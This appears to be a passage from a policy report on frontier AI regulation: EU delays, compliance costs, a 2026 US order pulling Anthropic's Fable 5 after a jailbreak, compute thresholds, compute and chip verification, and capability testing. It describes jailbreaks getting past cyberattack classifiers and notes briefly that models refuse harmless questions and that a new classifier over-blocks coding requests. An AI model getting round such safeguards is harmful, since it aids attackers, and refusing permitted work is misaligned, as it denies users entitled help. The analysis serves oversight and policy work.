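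Public sources are also unreliable evidence of companies' motives. A company that wants looser privacy rules has a reason to blame them for delaying a product that wasn't ready, while a company in talks with a regulator may prefer to say nothing. GovAI calls its attributions tentative and says that regulation was the primary cause in those 56 cases, not necessarily the only one. Even if it was wrong about a quarter of them, regulation would still be the primary cause in most of the 68 cases (42).

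Using the United States as the baseline can also hide delays caused by the AI Act. If the Act led a developer to spend an extra month on safety tests before releasing a model everywhere on the same day, Americans and Europeans would both wait an extra month, and the study would record no delay. This problem probably matters more for the AI Act than for privacy law, because a developer can test a model once for the whole world. The method can't detect delays from the California law either, unless a developer released a model in Europe first.

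*Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the study's co-authors, wants policymakers to consider delays to model access when they design and implement AI rules. His recommendation is compatible with keeping the rules.

### What compliance costs

The best-known cost estimates for the AI Act date from 2021, when it was still a proposal. A team led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, estimated for the European Commission that an AI system costing €170,000 would need €29,277 of compliance work a year if the Act classed it as high-risk, about 17% of the system's cost. An October 2026 news article, 송 (2026), *EU 고위험 AI 규제 2027년 12월로 미뤘지만…유럽 기업의 미국 추격엔 여전히 부담*, still gives a similar estimate, €29,300 per system a year, as a burden on European companies trying to catch up with American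 ones.

Also in 2021, Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that opposed the proposal, estimated that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. Mueller applied the CEPS study's 17% to AI spending in general. He treated all of that spending as high-risk, since €31 billion is 17% of about €182 billion.

The CEPS researchers objected that the requirements would cover only a small share of AI systems, which their study assumed to be 10%. They added that the 17% cost was for a company that had not already been doing any of the required work. The table applies both objections to Mueller's total. Its last row assumes, only as an illustration, that companies already do half the work.

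| Assumption | Spending affected | Added cost | Total over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rules cover all AI spending | €182 billion | 17% | €31 billion |
| The rules cover 10% of it | €18.2 billion | 17% | €3.1 billion |
| The rules cover 10%, and companies already do half the work | €18.2 billion | 8.5% | €1.5 billion |

CEPS's argument is stronger, because the Act exempts most systems from its high-risk requirements. But companies that can't tell whether their product is high-risk may comply just to be safe, which would raise the affected share above 10%. The 17% figure also excludes the cost of setting up a management system. Bentata and Bouzou cite an upper estimate of €240,000 for a business with one employee, so the setup could cost more than a €170,000 product.

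Neither estimate covers frontier models. The 2021 proposal had no separate duties for them, and the EU had to rework the Act after ChatGPT appeared, as CSIS recounts. Nobody seems to have published a similarly detailed estimate for the duties the EU then added, or for California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act.

If a frontier developer employed 50 people at $500,000 each a year to write its framework, run the required tests and file reports, compliance would cost roughly $25 million a year. That is 5% of revenue for a company at the states' $500 million threshold, but 0.25% of a $10 billion budget. The developer would need 3,400 compliance staff to spend 17% of that larger budget. The added cost should be lower than $25 million, since these companies already wrote frameworks and tested their models before any law required it.

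Actual spending may also understate the cost of full compliance, because a company that skips a duty doesn't pay for it. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, found 39 summaries in August 2026 and judged that about 20 more should have existed (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Staff time may be the smaller part of the cost of this duty, since a detailed summary could help competitors or give copyright holders grounds to sue.

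### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government forced two frontier models off the market in June 2026 without using any law on frontier AI. Anthropic had been restricting its Mythos models to selected organizations because of their hacking capabilities. On 9 June it released Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public. The two share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has stronger safeguards, including smaller AI systems, called classifiers, that block requests for help with cyberattacks.

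Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a White House call about something else. Officials sent him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Jassy told Bessent that he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. The next day the administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the models.

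Shortly after five that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get government approval before giving either model to anyone abroad or any foreign national in the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by ten that evening it had taken both models offline for everyone.

According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick's letter justified the export controls by citing a fear that military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. Officials also blamed Anthropic's conduct. A senior official complained in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026) that the company had not taken requests to fix the problem seriously.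 The same article reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. Another official told Politico that the order was "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

Trust was already low. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that Anthropic had added about 50 organizations to a list of 111 that the government had approved to use Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm's access when the government asked.

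Anthropic disputes much of the government's account. It said the government had explicitly approved Fable's release, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the order gave no details of the security concern. The company understood the jailbreak as essentially asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tested, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

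More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. On 26 June officials let a group of American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June they lifted the order entirely. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops harmless coding requests more often. The company promised to give the government earlier access to its most powerful models and to assign staff and computing power to joint testing.

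Anthropic published a detailed technical case, while the government's public case was mostly about the company's behavior. But Anthropic is an interested party, and the report that CAISI testers found both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong also comes from Anthropic. The way the dispute ended doesn't show which side was right. If one new classifier satisfied officials, the flaw may have been as narrow as Anthropic said, but then the company could perhaps have fixed it without an order, as officials wanted.

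### Sudden orders and settled law

In terms of delay alone, the order had a fairly small effect. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can handle grows by a factor of about 1.13 in 19 days, which is how far behind users fall if they lose the newest model for that long. A law that made every model wait 30 days for approval would keep users behind by a factor of about 1.21 at all times. Anthropic's other models also stayed online, so its customers could still use those.

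The surprise did more damage than the delay. A developer can plan for a 30-day review and do much of its own testing during it, and customers don't build products on a model they haven't received yet. Fable's customers, however, lost a model they were already using. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) argues that the order signaled to foreign customers that they shouldn't rely on American AI. GMF's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that Chinese models can reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, so those customers have an alternative that American export controls can't block.

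GovAI concluded that American security policy may now threaten Europeans' access to AI models more than European regulation does. Developers had begun to limit their most dangerous models to selected organizations, and the June order had removed even a publicly available one. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) reported that the EU had waited three months for access. A study of European rules alone would miss delays with American causes.

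The order also shows that a rule can be expensive even when nobody can properly check compliance. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* explains that officials enforce ordinary export controls with serial numbers and site visits, but a model in the cloud has neither. Anthropic couldn't separate foreigners from Americans, so it could obey only by cutting off both. AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* considers it plausible that officials intended to block Fable for everyone and used export controls because they were available.

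The order's legal basis was weak. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies, and an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Other specialists pointed out that export rules don't cover remote access, which is how users reach these models. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground".

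The realistic alternative to a strict AI law may sometimes be an improvised order, rather than the market opponents usually compare it with, in which developers release models when they like. The United States had no federal licensing law for frontier models in June 2026. Yet only ten days after President Trump's order on voluntary testing ruled out mandatory licensing, Lutnick issued an order that left Anthropic needing a license. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticizes that order as part of a "volatile" approach.

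Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The expedited hearing in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would have partly provided this. But a hearing needs a standard, and the industry has no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model immune to jailbreaks, so the standard can't be that a model has none.

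Anthropic has started to draft a scale for scoring jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find the technique. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's jailbreak would score very low on the first criterion. Had the scale existed, officials might still have disagreed, but both sides would have been using the same criteria.

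Even with a statute, an administration could still use export controls when it found the statute too slow, unless Congress also limited their use. It is hard to predict how often this would happen, because the June order followed months of conflict between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military use of the company's models. But the order was not entirely an isolated case. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

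### Europe's postponement

The EU has delayed part of the AI Act through a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed in November 2025. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* (2026), the EU published the final regulation on 24 July 2026, and it took effect three days later.

The amendments mainly postpone the duties on high-risk systems, which would have applied from 2 August 2026. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that already have to meet EU safety law.

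One reason for the delay, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, is that companies should have the necessary technical standards and guidelines before the requirements begin. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that businesses had worried about the August date because too few standards and guidelines were ready. The amendments are also meant to simplify the Act and reduce its burden, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

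Until someone specifies how accurate a recruitment program must be, its developer can't budget for compliance and an inspector can't test for it. The postponement is good evidence that the EU set its deadlines before it had the means to apply the rules. It doesn't show that the high-risk duties slowed innovation directly, because they haven't taken effect. Companies still spent money preparing for them, and those that prepared on time have benefited least. The regulation postponing the duties took effect only six days before the old deadline, so a cautious company could not safely have waited.

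Frontier developers got much less relief. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the AI Office's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, as planned. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says that the amendments expanded the office's enforcement role and added new prohibited uses of AI. But they slightly loosened data protection law by letting more companies process personal data to detect bias.

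The Commission also wants to make data protection rules easier to apply to AI development, and the European Parliament was still considering this proposal when Markeviciute wrote about it in July. If GovAI is right about what delayed models in Europe, this proposal matters more than postponing the rules on recruitment software, because of the two, only the data protection change could affect whether companies release image and voice models there on time.

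### The missing data

Extending GovAI's list of releases would be an easy start. The four companies averaged about 47 releases a year. If the AI Act now held back 5% of them from the EU, the chance of seeing no such case would be 9% over one year (0.95^47) and less than 1% over two. Two years without a case would be strong evidence that the Act rarely keeps models out of the EU, if companies kept releasing models at that rate.

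To detect delays that affect every country, researchers would also need to know when a developer considered each model ready and what it did between then and the release. Developers could record the reasons for any wait as it happened and give those records to a regulator in confidence. They might still exaggerate the role of regulation, but a record made before anyone knew how the release would go would be more believable than a later public statement.

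Data on what AI rules cost developers would have to separate the work the rules added from work developers already did. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) is a first look at the Act's impact on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but mentions of a law don't measure what anyone spent to obey it. A developer's total safety budget isn't a much better measure, because it includes tests the company would run anyway. It would be most useful to compare the hours the same teams spent on frameworks, tests and reports before and after each duty began.

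The cost of the yearly audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should be easier to measure. A developer that has never hired an outside auditor can count the whole fee as a new cost and record the hours its staff spend answering the auditor's questions. The state could ask for the fee, the staff hours and the length of any release delay caused by the audit with each audit report.

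## Can a law identify the right models by computing power, and check what developers report?

Most duties on frontier developers apply only above a compute threshold, so a regulator has to find out how much computing a model took before it can enforce them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, accepts that regulating dangerous capabilities themselves would be more direct. But developers often discover what a model can do only after training or even releasing it. Before training begins, they already know roughly how much computing they will use, because they have to plan and pay for the chips.

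Computing on this scale is also expensive, so it roughly indicates which developers can afford to comply. Officials can measure computing power, unlike the quality of a company's data or ideas. Ansari points out that computing power is physical. A large training run needs a building full of chips and a lot of electricity, so outsiders have some chance of noticing it.

### Estimating a model's training compute

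The usual estimate for a language model is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) it trains on. For each token, the model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. The training software then works out how to adjust the parameters, which takes about four more.

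A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 40 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) = 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

A main training run of 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP is almost ten times the EU's threshold of 10^25 but 4% below the American threshold of 10^26. Developers usually follow the main run with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the software adjusts it to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If that adds 10% to the computing used, the total is 1.056 × 10^26 FLOP, and the American laws apply.

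The formula assumes that the model uses all its parameters for every token. Many recent models use only some of them, and for those, N should be the number used per token. If the example model used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its main run would take 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, just below even the EU's threshold. Officials therefore can't tell from a model's advertised size which laws cover it.

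Developers can also estimate compute from their hardware, by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they reached. For example, 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 days at half their peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second would perform about 9.6 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow either method, provided the developer believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reported 9.6 × 10^25 operations could therefore have used between 6.7 × 10^25 and 1.25 × 10^26. That is precise enough to establish that the model is above the EU's threshold, but not whether it is above the American one.

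### What each law counts

The Commission says developers should generally count all computing that contributes to a model's capabilities, with several exceptions. California's shorter definition includes the initial training and any later fine-tuning or modifications, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. New York's amended law follows California's approach, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains.

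| Computing used for | EU AI Act | California SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating private synthetic (machine-written) training data | Counts, including data the developer discards | Not addressed |
| Generating synthetic data that anyone can access | Does not count | Not addressed |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | Does not count | Not addressed |
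| Safety tests and failed experiments | Does not count | Not addressed |
| Answering users after release | Does not count | Does not count |

Whether a law applies can depend on how it counts the computing used to generate synthetic data. Suppose the developer in the example used an older model of the same size to generate 10 trillion tokens of training data, and kept only the best tenth. At two operations per parameter per token, generating all the tokens would take 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The EU counts all of this computing, which brings the total to 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP even without any reinforcement learning. The model would be a frontier model in California only if the state counted it too.

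The EU also places a developer's duties on some companies that modify someone else's model. According to Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, the test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the example model, a third is 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company could use three times the EU's threshold to change the model without taking on those duties. The rule works better for smaller models, where it spares the many businesses that only make light adjustments.

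### Does computing power track danger?

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lowest rate, developers could match a 10^26 FLOP model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP two years later. At the highest, they would need only 2.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. The range is too wide to plan with, but even the lowest estimate would make a fixed threshold out of date within a few years.

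This suggests that legislators should lower their thresholds, yet most of the pressure in Europe is to raise them. The computing used for the largest models has also doubled about every six months. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Some experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also supported revising it. By April 2026, tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 FLOP within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation and had listed a review among its priorities for the year, but it had not committed to an update.

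The two sides want the threshold to cover different models. A threshold meant to cover every model as dangerous as today's best has to fall as training becomes more efficient. It suits a law against releasing something already known to be dangerous. A law that requires developers to investigate unknown risks is better suited to a threshold that covers only the few newest and most capable models, whose dangers nobody understands yet. That threshold has to rise as developers use more computing, so no single number can serve both purposes.

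Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a larger one's outputs, further weakens the link between compute and capability. The small model gains ability that its own training compute doesn't reflect. New York's original law covered models distilled from frontier models, but the March 2026 amendments removed this provision, as Cooley notes. Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model privately generates 10 trillion tokens to train a 40-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model takes 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the data takes 8 × 10^24, so the total under the EU's rules is 1.04 × 10^25, just over its threshold. Under the American state laws, the total is at most about a tenth of the threshold.

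A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more computing on each answer. Two customers may get very different results from the same model because one pays for far more computing. *Beyond Training* (2026) reviewed the existing thresholds and found that none imposes a duty based on the computing used to run a model. Such a threshold would be hard to add to present laws because a developer can't know before release how much computing its customers will use. Testers can partly make up for this gap by giving the model a generous amount of computing.

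Some small models may be dangerous because they are specialized. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. She expected that the thresholds governments had set would not reduce risk. In the EU, lowering the threshold wouldn't cover specialized models, because it applies only to general-purpose ones. The European Commission says that a model trained only to simulate physical systems is not a general-purpose model, even if training it took 10^24 FLOP. By the same reasoning, the duties on general-purpose models would not cover a model that could only design proteins, however harmful the proteins.

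### A first filter, and the alternatives

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that a threshold only identifies which models to examine more closely. Belfield argues that passing it should trigger tests and other scrutiny, and that it should rise over time so that it affects only a few models. The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable one at present. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, would keep the EU's threshold but raise it to 10^26 FLOP and review it regularly.

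This is a good answer to complaints that a threshold includes harmless models. A developer with a harmless model loses some time and money on tests, and in the EU it can contest the classification. The defense is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because the first filter removes them before anyone examines them. In the EU, the Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it first has to learn that the model is dangerous. California relies on updating its law. A state department must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 2027, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The recommendations take into account whether outsiders can verify which developers and models the law covers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

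Revenue is much easier to verify, because companies' accountants and auditors already measure it, but it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a developer's models are. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and nothing yet to sell could train the most capable model in the world and stay below the states' $500 million revenue threshold. It would still be a frontier developer under those laws, but it would avoid the heaviest duties.

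New York's original law also used the cost of training, covering only models that took more than $100 million of computing. At $2 per chip-hour, training the example model, including its reinforcement learning, would cost about $119 million. If the price fell to $1.50, the same training would cost $89 million and the law would no longer cover the model, though the model would be just as dangerous. A dollar threshold spares small companies, but it exempts more capable models each year as computing gets cheaper.

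Legislators could instead regulate models that score above a set level on capability tests. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines*, the EU's AI Office thought in 2025 that such tests were "too immature" to classify models reliably. Even with better tests, a law would still have to specify which developers must run them. It is probably sensible to require tests from developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, and to base their other obligations on the results. California, New York and Illinois have enacted only part of this, since developers there write their own capability thresholds.

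### Developers' own reports

Ansari found that the EU, the United States and the UK all rely on compute figures reported by developers, and that none has an independent technical way to check those figures or to confirm that a developer has disclosed every relevant training run.

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order requiring developers in the United States to report training above a compute threshold. Cloud companies also had to verify the identity of foreign customers and report clusters (groups of connected chips) that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second, if the connections between the chips were fast enough. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it. Ansari takes the order as evidence that governments can run such a system. This evidence is thin because the rule lasted only 15 months and nobody tested whether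 the reporting would work with a company that had something to hide.

The rule also set separate thresholds for a cluster's peak speed and for the total computation used to train a model. A cluster performing 10^20 operations per second would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The 25,000 chips in the example have a quarter of that speed at their peak, so the cloud company would not have had to report them. Running at half their peak, they would still reach 10^26 operations in 94 days, and officials would have depended on the developer to tell them.

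Regulators could check self-reports by asking for both the estimate from the model's size and the estimate from its hardware. If a developer reported 9.6 × 10^25 FLOP but had run 25,000 chips at half speed for 180 days, the chips would have done twice the reported work. The difference could well be innocent, because developers also run tests and failed experiments that the EU doesn't count. Officials could ask for records of that other work, and knowingly false answers could bring penalties. This method needs no new technology, but it only checks whether a developer's account is consistent, so it could miss a whole cluster that the developer concealed.

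### Cloud records and power meters

Cloud companies already record which chips each customer used and for how long, for billing. Ansari considers it possible to use these records for regulation now. Officials could check a developer's account of a training run against that of a cloud company, which usually has no reason to lie. However, the records don't cover developers that own their data centers, and if a customer uses several cloud companies, each sees only its own part of the work. Regulators would have to combine the records, which would require reliable identity checks on customers. Ansari considers such checks achievable in the near term.

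A billing record doesn't show what the customer was computing. Researchers have trained software to recognize AI training from signs such as power use and network traffic, and it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. Suppose a provider ran 10,000 large jobs in a year and 100 of them were AI training. If the software were 95% accurate on both kinds of job, it would find 95 of the 100 but also flag 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms would be false. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who were trying to deceive it.

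Power meters are already common in data centers and can show that a large cluster is running. But on their own they can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often these meters would raise false alarms.

Baker and colleagues suggest using sensors like these to check that a developer's declared work accounts for everything its chips did. At full speed, the 25,000 chips could perform 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. If inspectors knew the share of full speed only to within 10 percentage points, they would be unsure about 1.9 × 10^25 operations, almost twice the EU's threshold. Power readings could confirm a developer's rough total today, but inspectors would need much better models of how chips use power to rule out a second, secret training run.

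Chips could also count their own operations. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but they are meant for finding faults, and software can access them. Ansari therefore considers them useful when data center operators cooperate, but the weakest option when they don't. Counters that resist tampering still need years of development.

### Chip tracking and smuggling

Tracking would rely on how few companies can make advanced AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes almost all of the most advanced processors, three companies make the special memory those processors need, and only one, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip as it left the factory and follow it to a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to keep new chips under control. It would not cover chips already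 in use.

Export controls come closest to testing this in practice. The United States has restricted sales of its best AI chips to China since October 2022. According to Ansari, the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale, notice when a buyer in a third country passes it on, and stop restricted users from renting the same chips through the cloud. The controls give officials no way to do any of this.

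Smugglers have taken advantage of this. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The middle estimate is enough chips for five clusters the size of the one in the example, but the low estimate is too few for even one. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is around 5,000 chips, a small part of the middle estimate.

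Chip smuggling is stronger evidence of weak export paperwork than of a flaw in the method Koopmanschap and Barten describe. The American controls relied mainly on sellers' paperwork and criminal investigations, and nobody followed individual chips from the factory. As a way of counting chips, they failed, because they left it unclear whether 10,000 or 300,000 were missing. Smugglers also earn large profits from moving chips to buyers who can't get them legally, while a Californian developer can buy as many as it can pay for and has much less reason to hide where they are.

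Treaty designers have given the problem surprisingly little attention. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two include measures to detect illegal trade in chips. Unless someone checks it, a registry lists only what owners have declared.

Location checks could help regulators track chips. A trusted server sends a chip a message, the chip replies with a digital signature made with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. This is precise enough to distinguish California from China, but not to distinguish neighboring data centers. Nvidia described optional software for locating chips in December 2025, but a regulator would need a version that owners couldn't switch off or fake. Even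 then, the check wouldn't show what a chip was computing, and it couldn't locate older chips that lacked the feature.

### Recording a cluster's data traffic

A developer has little use for a secretly trained model unless the model or its answers can leave the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes recording everything that goes in and out. A device on each cable would compute a hash of the data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the original. The device would send only the hash to the inspector, and the developer would keep the data. Later, the inspector could choose some hashes at random and ask for the data behind them to be sent to a separate secure facility. The facility would rerun the computation to check whether it gave the recorded result, without showing the data to the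 inspector.

Random checks can cover a huge volume of traffic. If a developer misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999^3200). That chance would fall to about 0.3% if only one record in a million were false, so random checks are much less useful for catching violations that affect very few records.

The method is still a design, but it could eventually give strong evidence that a cluster did only the work its owner declared, without either side having to trust a processor the other had built. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but other parts of the system are less advanced. Rerunning an AI computation doesn't always give exactly the same answer, which leaves some room for error or deception. Inspectors would also have to make sure the building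 had no other connection to the outside, and someone would have to decide whether the declared work was legal.

### Undeclared computers

Inspectors can't put recording devices on a cluster they don't know exists. Cankaya and colleagues' design doesn't cover hidden computers, and developers' reports and cloud records aren't much help in finding them. To find them, inspectors would need satellite images, building permits, electricity data, informants and intelligence agencies.

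Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It could place only 15% of all the chips in specific buildings, though it looked only for large sites and used public information, so a government could certainly do better. But even a register that was 99% complete would miss about 200,000 chips, enough for eight clusters of 25,000.

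Analysts can reliably use satellites to find data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, roughly enough for 10,000 H100 chips. The cluster in the example would draw about 25 megawatts, so they should be able to find it today. If training became three times as efficient in a year, a developer could then train an equally capable model in the same 90 days with about 8 megawatts, below the 10-megawatt limit. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden computers to fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

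This is a more urgent problem for treaties than for state laws. California, New York and Illinois could start comparing developers' compute figures with cloud and electricity records now, and a developer would then have to deceive several organizations to hide a large training run. But these comparisons will protect the public only while dangerous models need large clusters. *The Closing Window* warns that governing AI through compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

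## Can tests show whether a model meets a safety standard?

Officials can use a compute threshold to choose which models to examine, but they need a test to decide whether a model is safe enough. A test that can keep a product off the market has to be better than one researchers use to compare models.

The breath test for drunk drivers has what a legal test needs. It measures a defined property, the alcohol in a driver's body, and two machines should give nearly the same reading. The law sets a limit, which in most American states is 0.08% alcohol in the blood. Technicians know how large the machines' errors tend to be. Decades of crash records connect alcohol levels with accidents, though the test doesn't measure how badly anyone drives.

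AI evaluations seldom have all of this, and even a company's own threshold can be hard to apply. Anthropic's safety policy has one for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". It is met when Anthropic observes or expects progress in capabilities twice as fast as before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In early November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that it already had. Cotra works at METR but was writing independently, and relied partly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which warns that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Without an agreed way to measure the speed of AI progress, a court deciding whether it had doubled would have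 to choose between experts.

### One model, many scores

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, each made up of slightly different versions of one problem. The researchers asked every question six times and used the results to calculate how often a model would get all four versions right four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

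The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they answered 86% correctly all 16 times. If their mistakes had been scattered at random, that average would have been about 60% (0.969^16). It was higher because many of the mistakes were on a few questions that a model got wrong every time. A small gap between models on a single try can also become a large one when all 16 answers must be correct. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the first measure and 29.4 points behind on the second.

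These figures overstate how often models fail at ordinary simple requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model got wrong. People also made mistakes, answering about 91% of the groups' original questions correctly.

A law would have to specify which kind of score counts, and the right choice depends on the danger. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on a 50% success rate. That rate is convenient for comparing models, but it would be a poor legal limit on dangerous abilities. A model that completes a harmful task one time in five would fall below the limit, yet someone who made ten independent attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8^10). Repeated attempts also weaken safeguards. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has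 a 63% chance of getting through at least once.

Scores also depend on how the testers set up the model. On the 16-answer measure, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 35.3% at a low reasoning setting and 67.6% at the highest. Gemini 3.6 Flash went from 8% with almost no reasoning to 44.7% with a lot. The scores might have been higher still if Kelly and colleagues had given the models a search engine or other software. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to use that ability once. If the model fails, they may not have found the right prompt or tools.

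Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Opus 5.5 declined to answer harmless questions 1.6% of the time, which lowered its consistency score by 4.4 points. Refusals would presumably be much more common in a test of weapons knowledge. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it to stop refusing, so testers have to remove its safeguards to find out what it can do.

The answer key may be wrong too. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known test of expert knowledge, and found that the official answers to 16 were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that solved all 99 correctly would score about 84%. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions that had already passed a check with human volunteers, and discarded 115 groups for ambiguous wording, wrong answers or similar faults. The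 audit is reassuring about the questions they kept, but few developers would accept a ban based on a test that hadn't been audited this way.

### Tests that wear out

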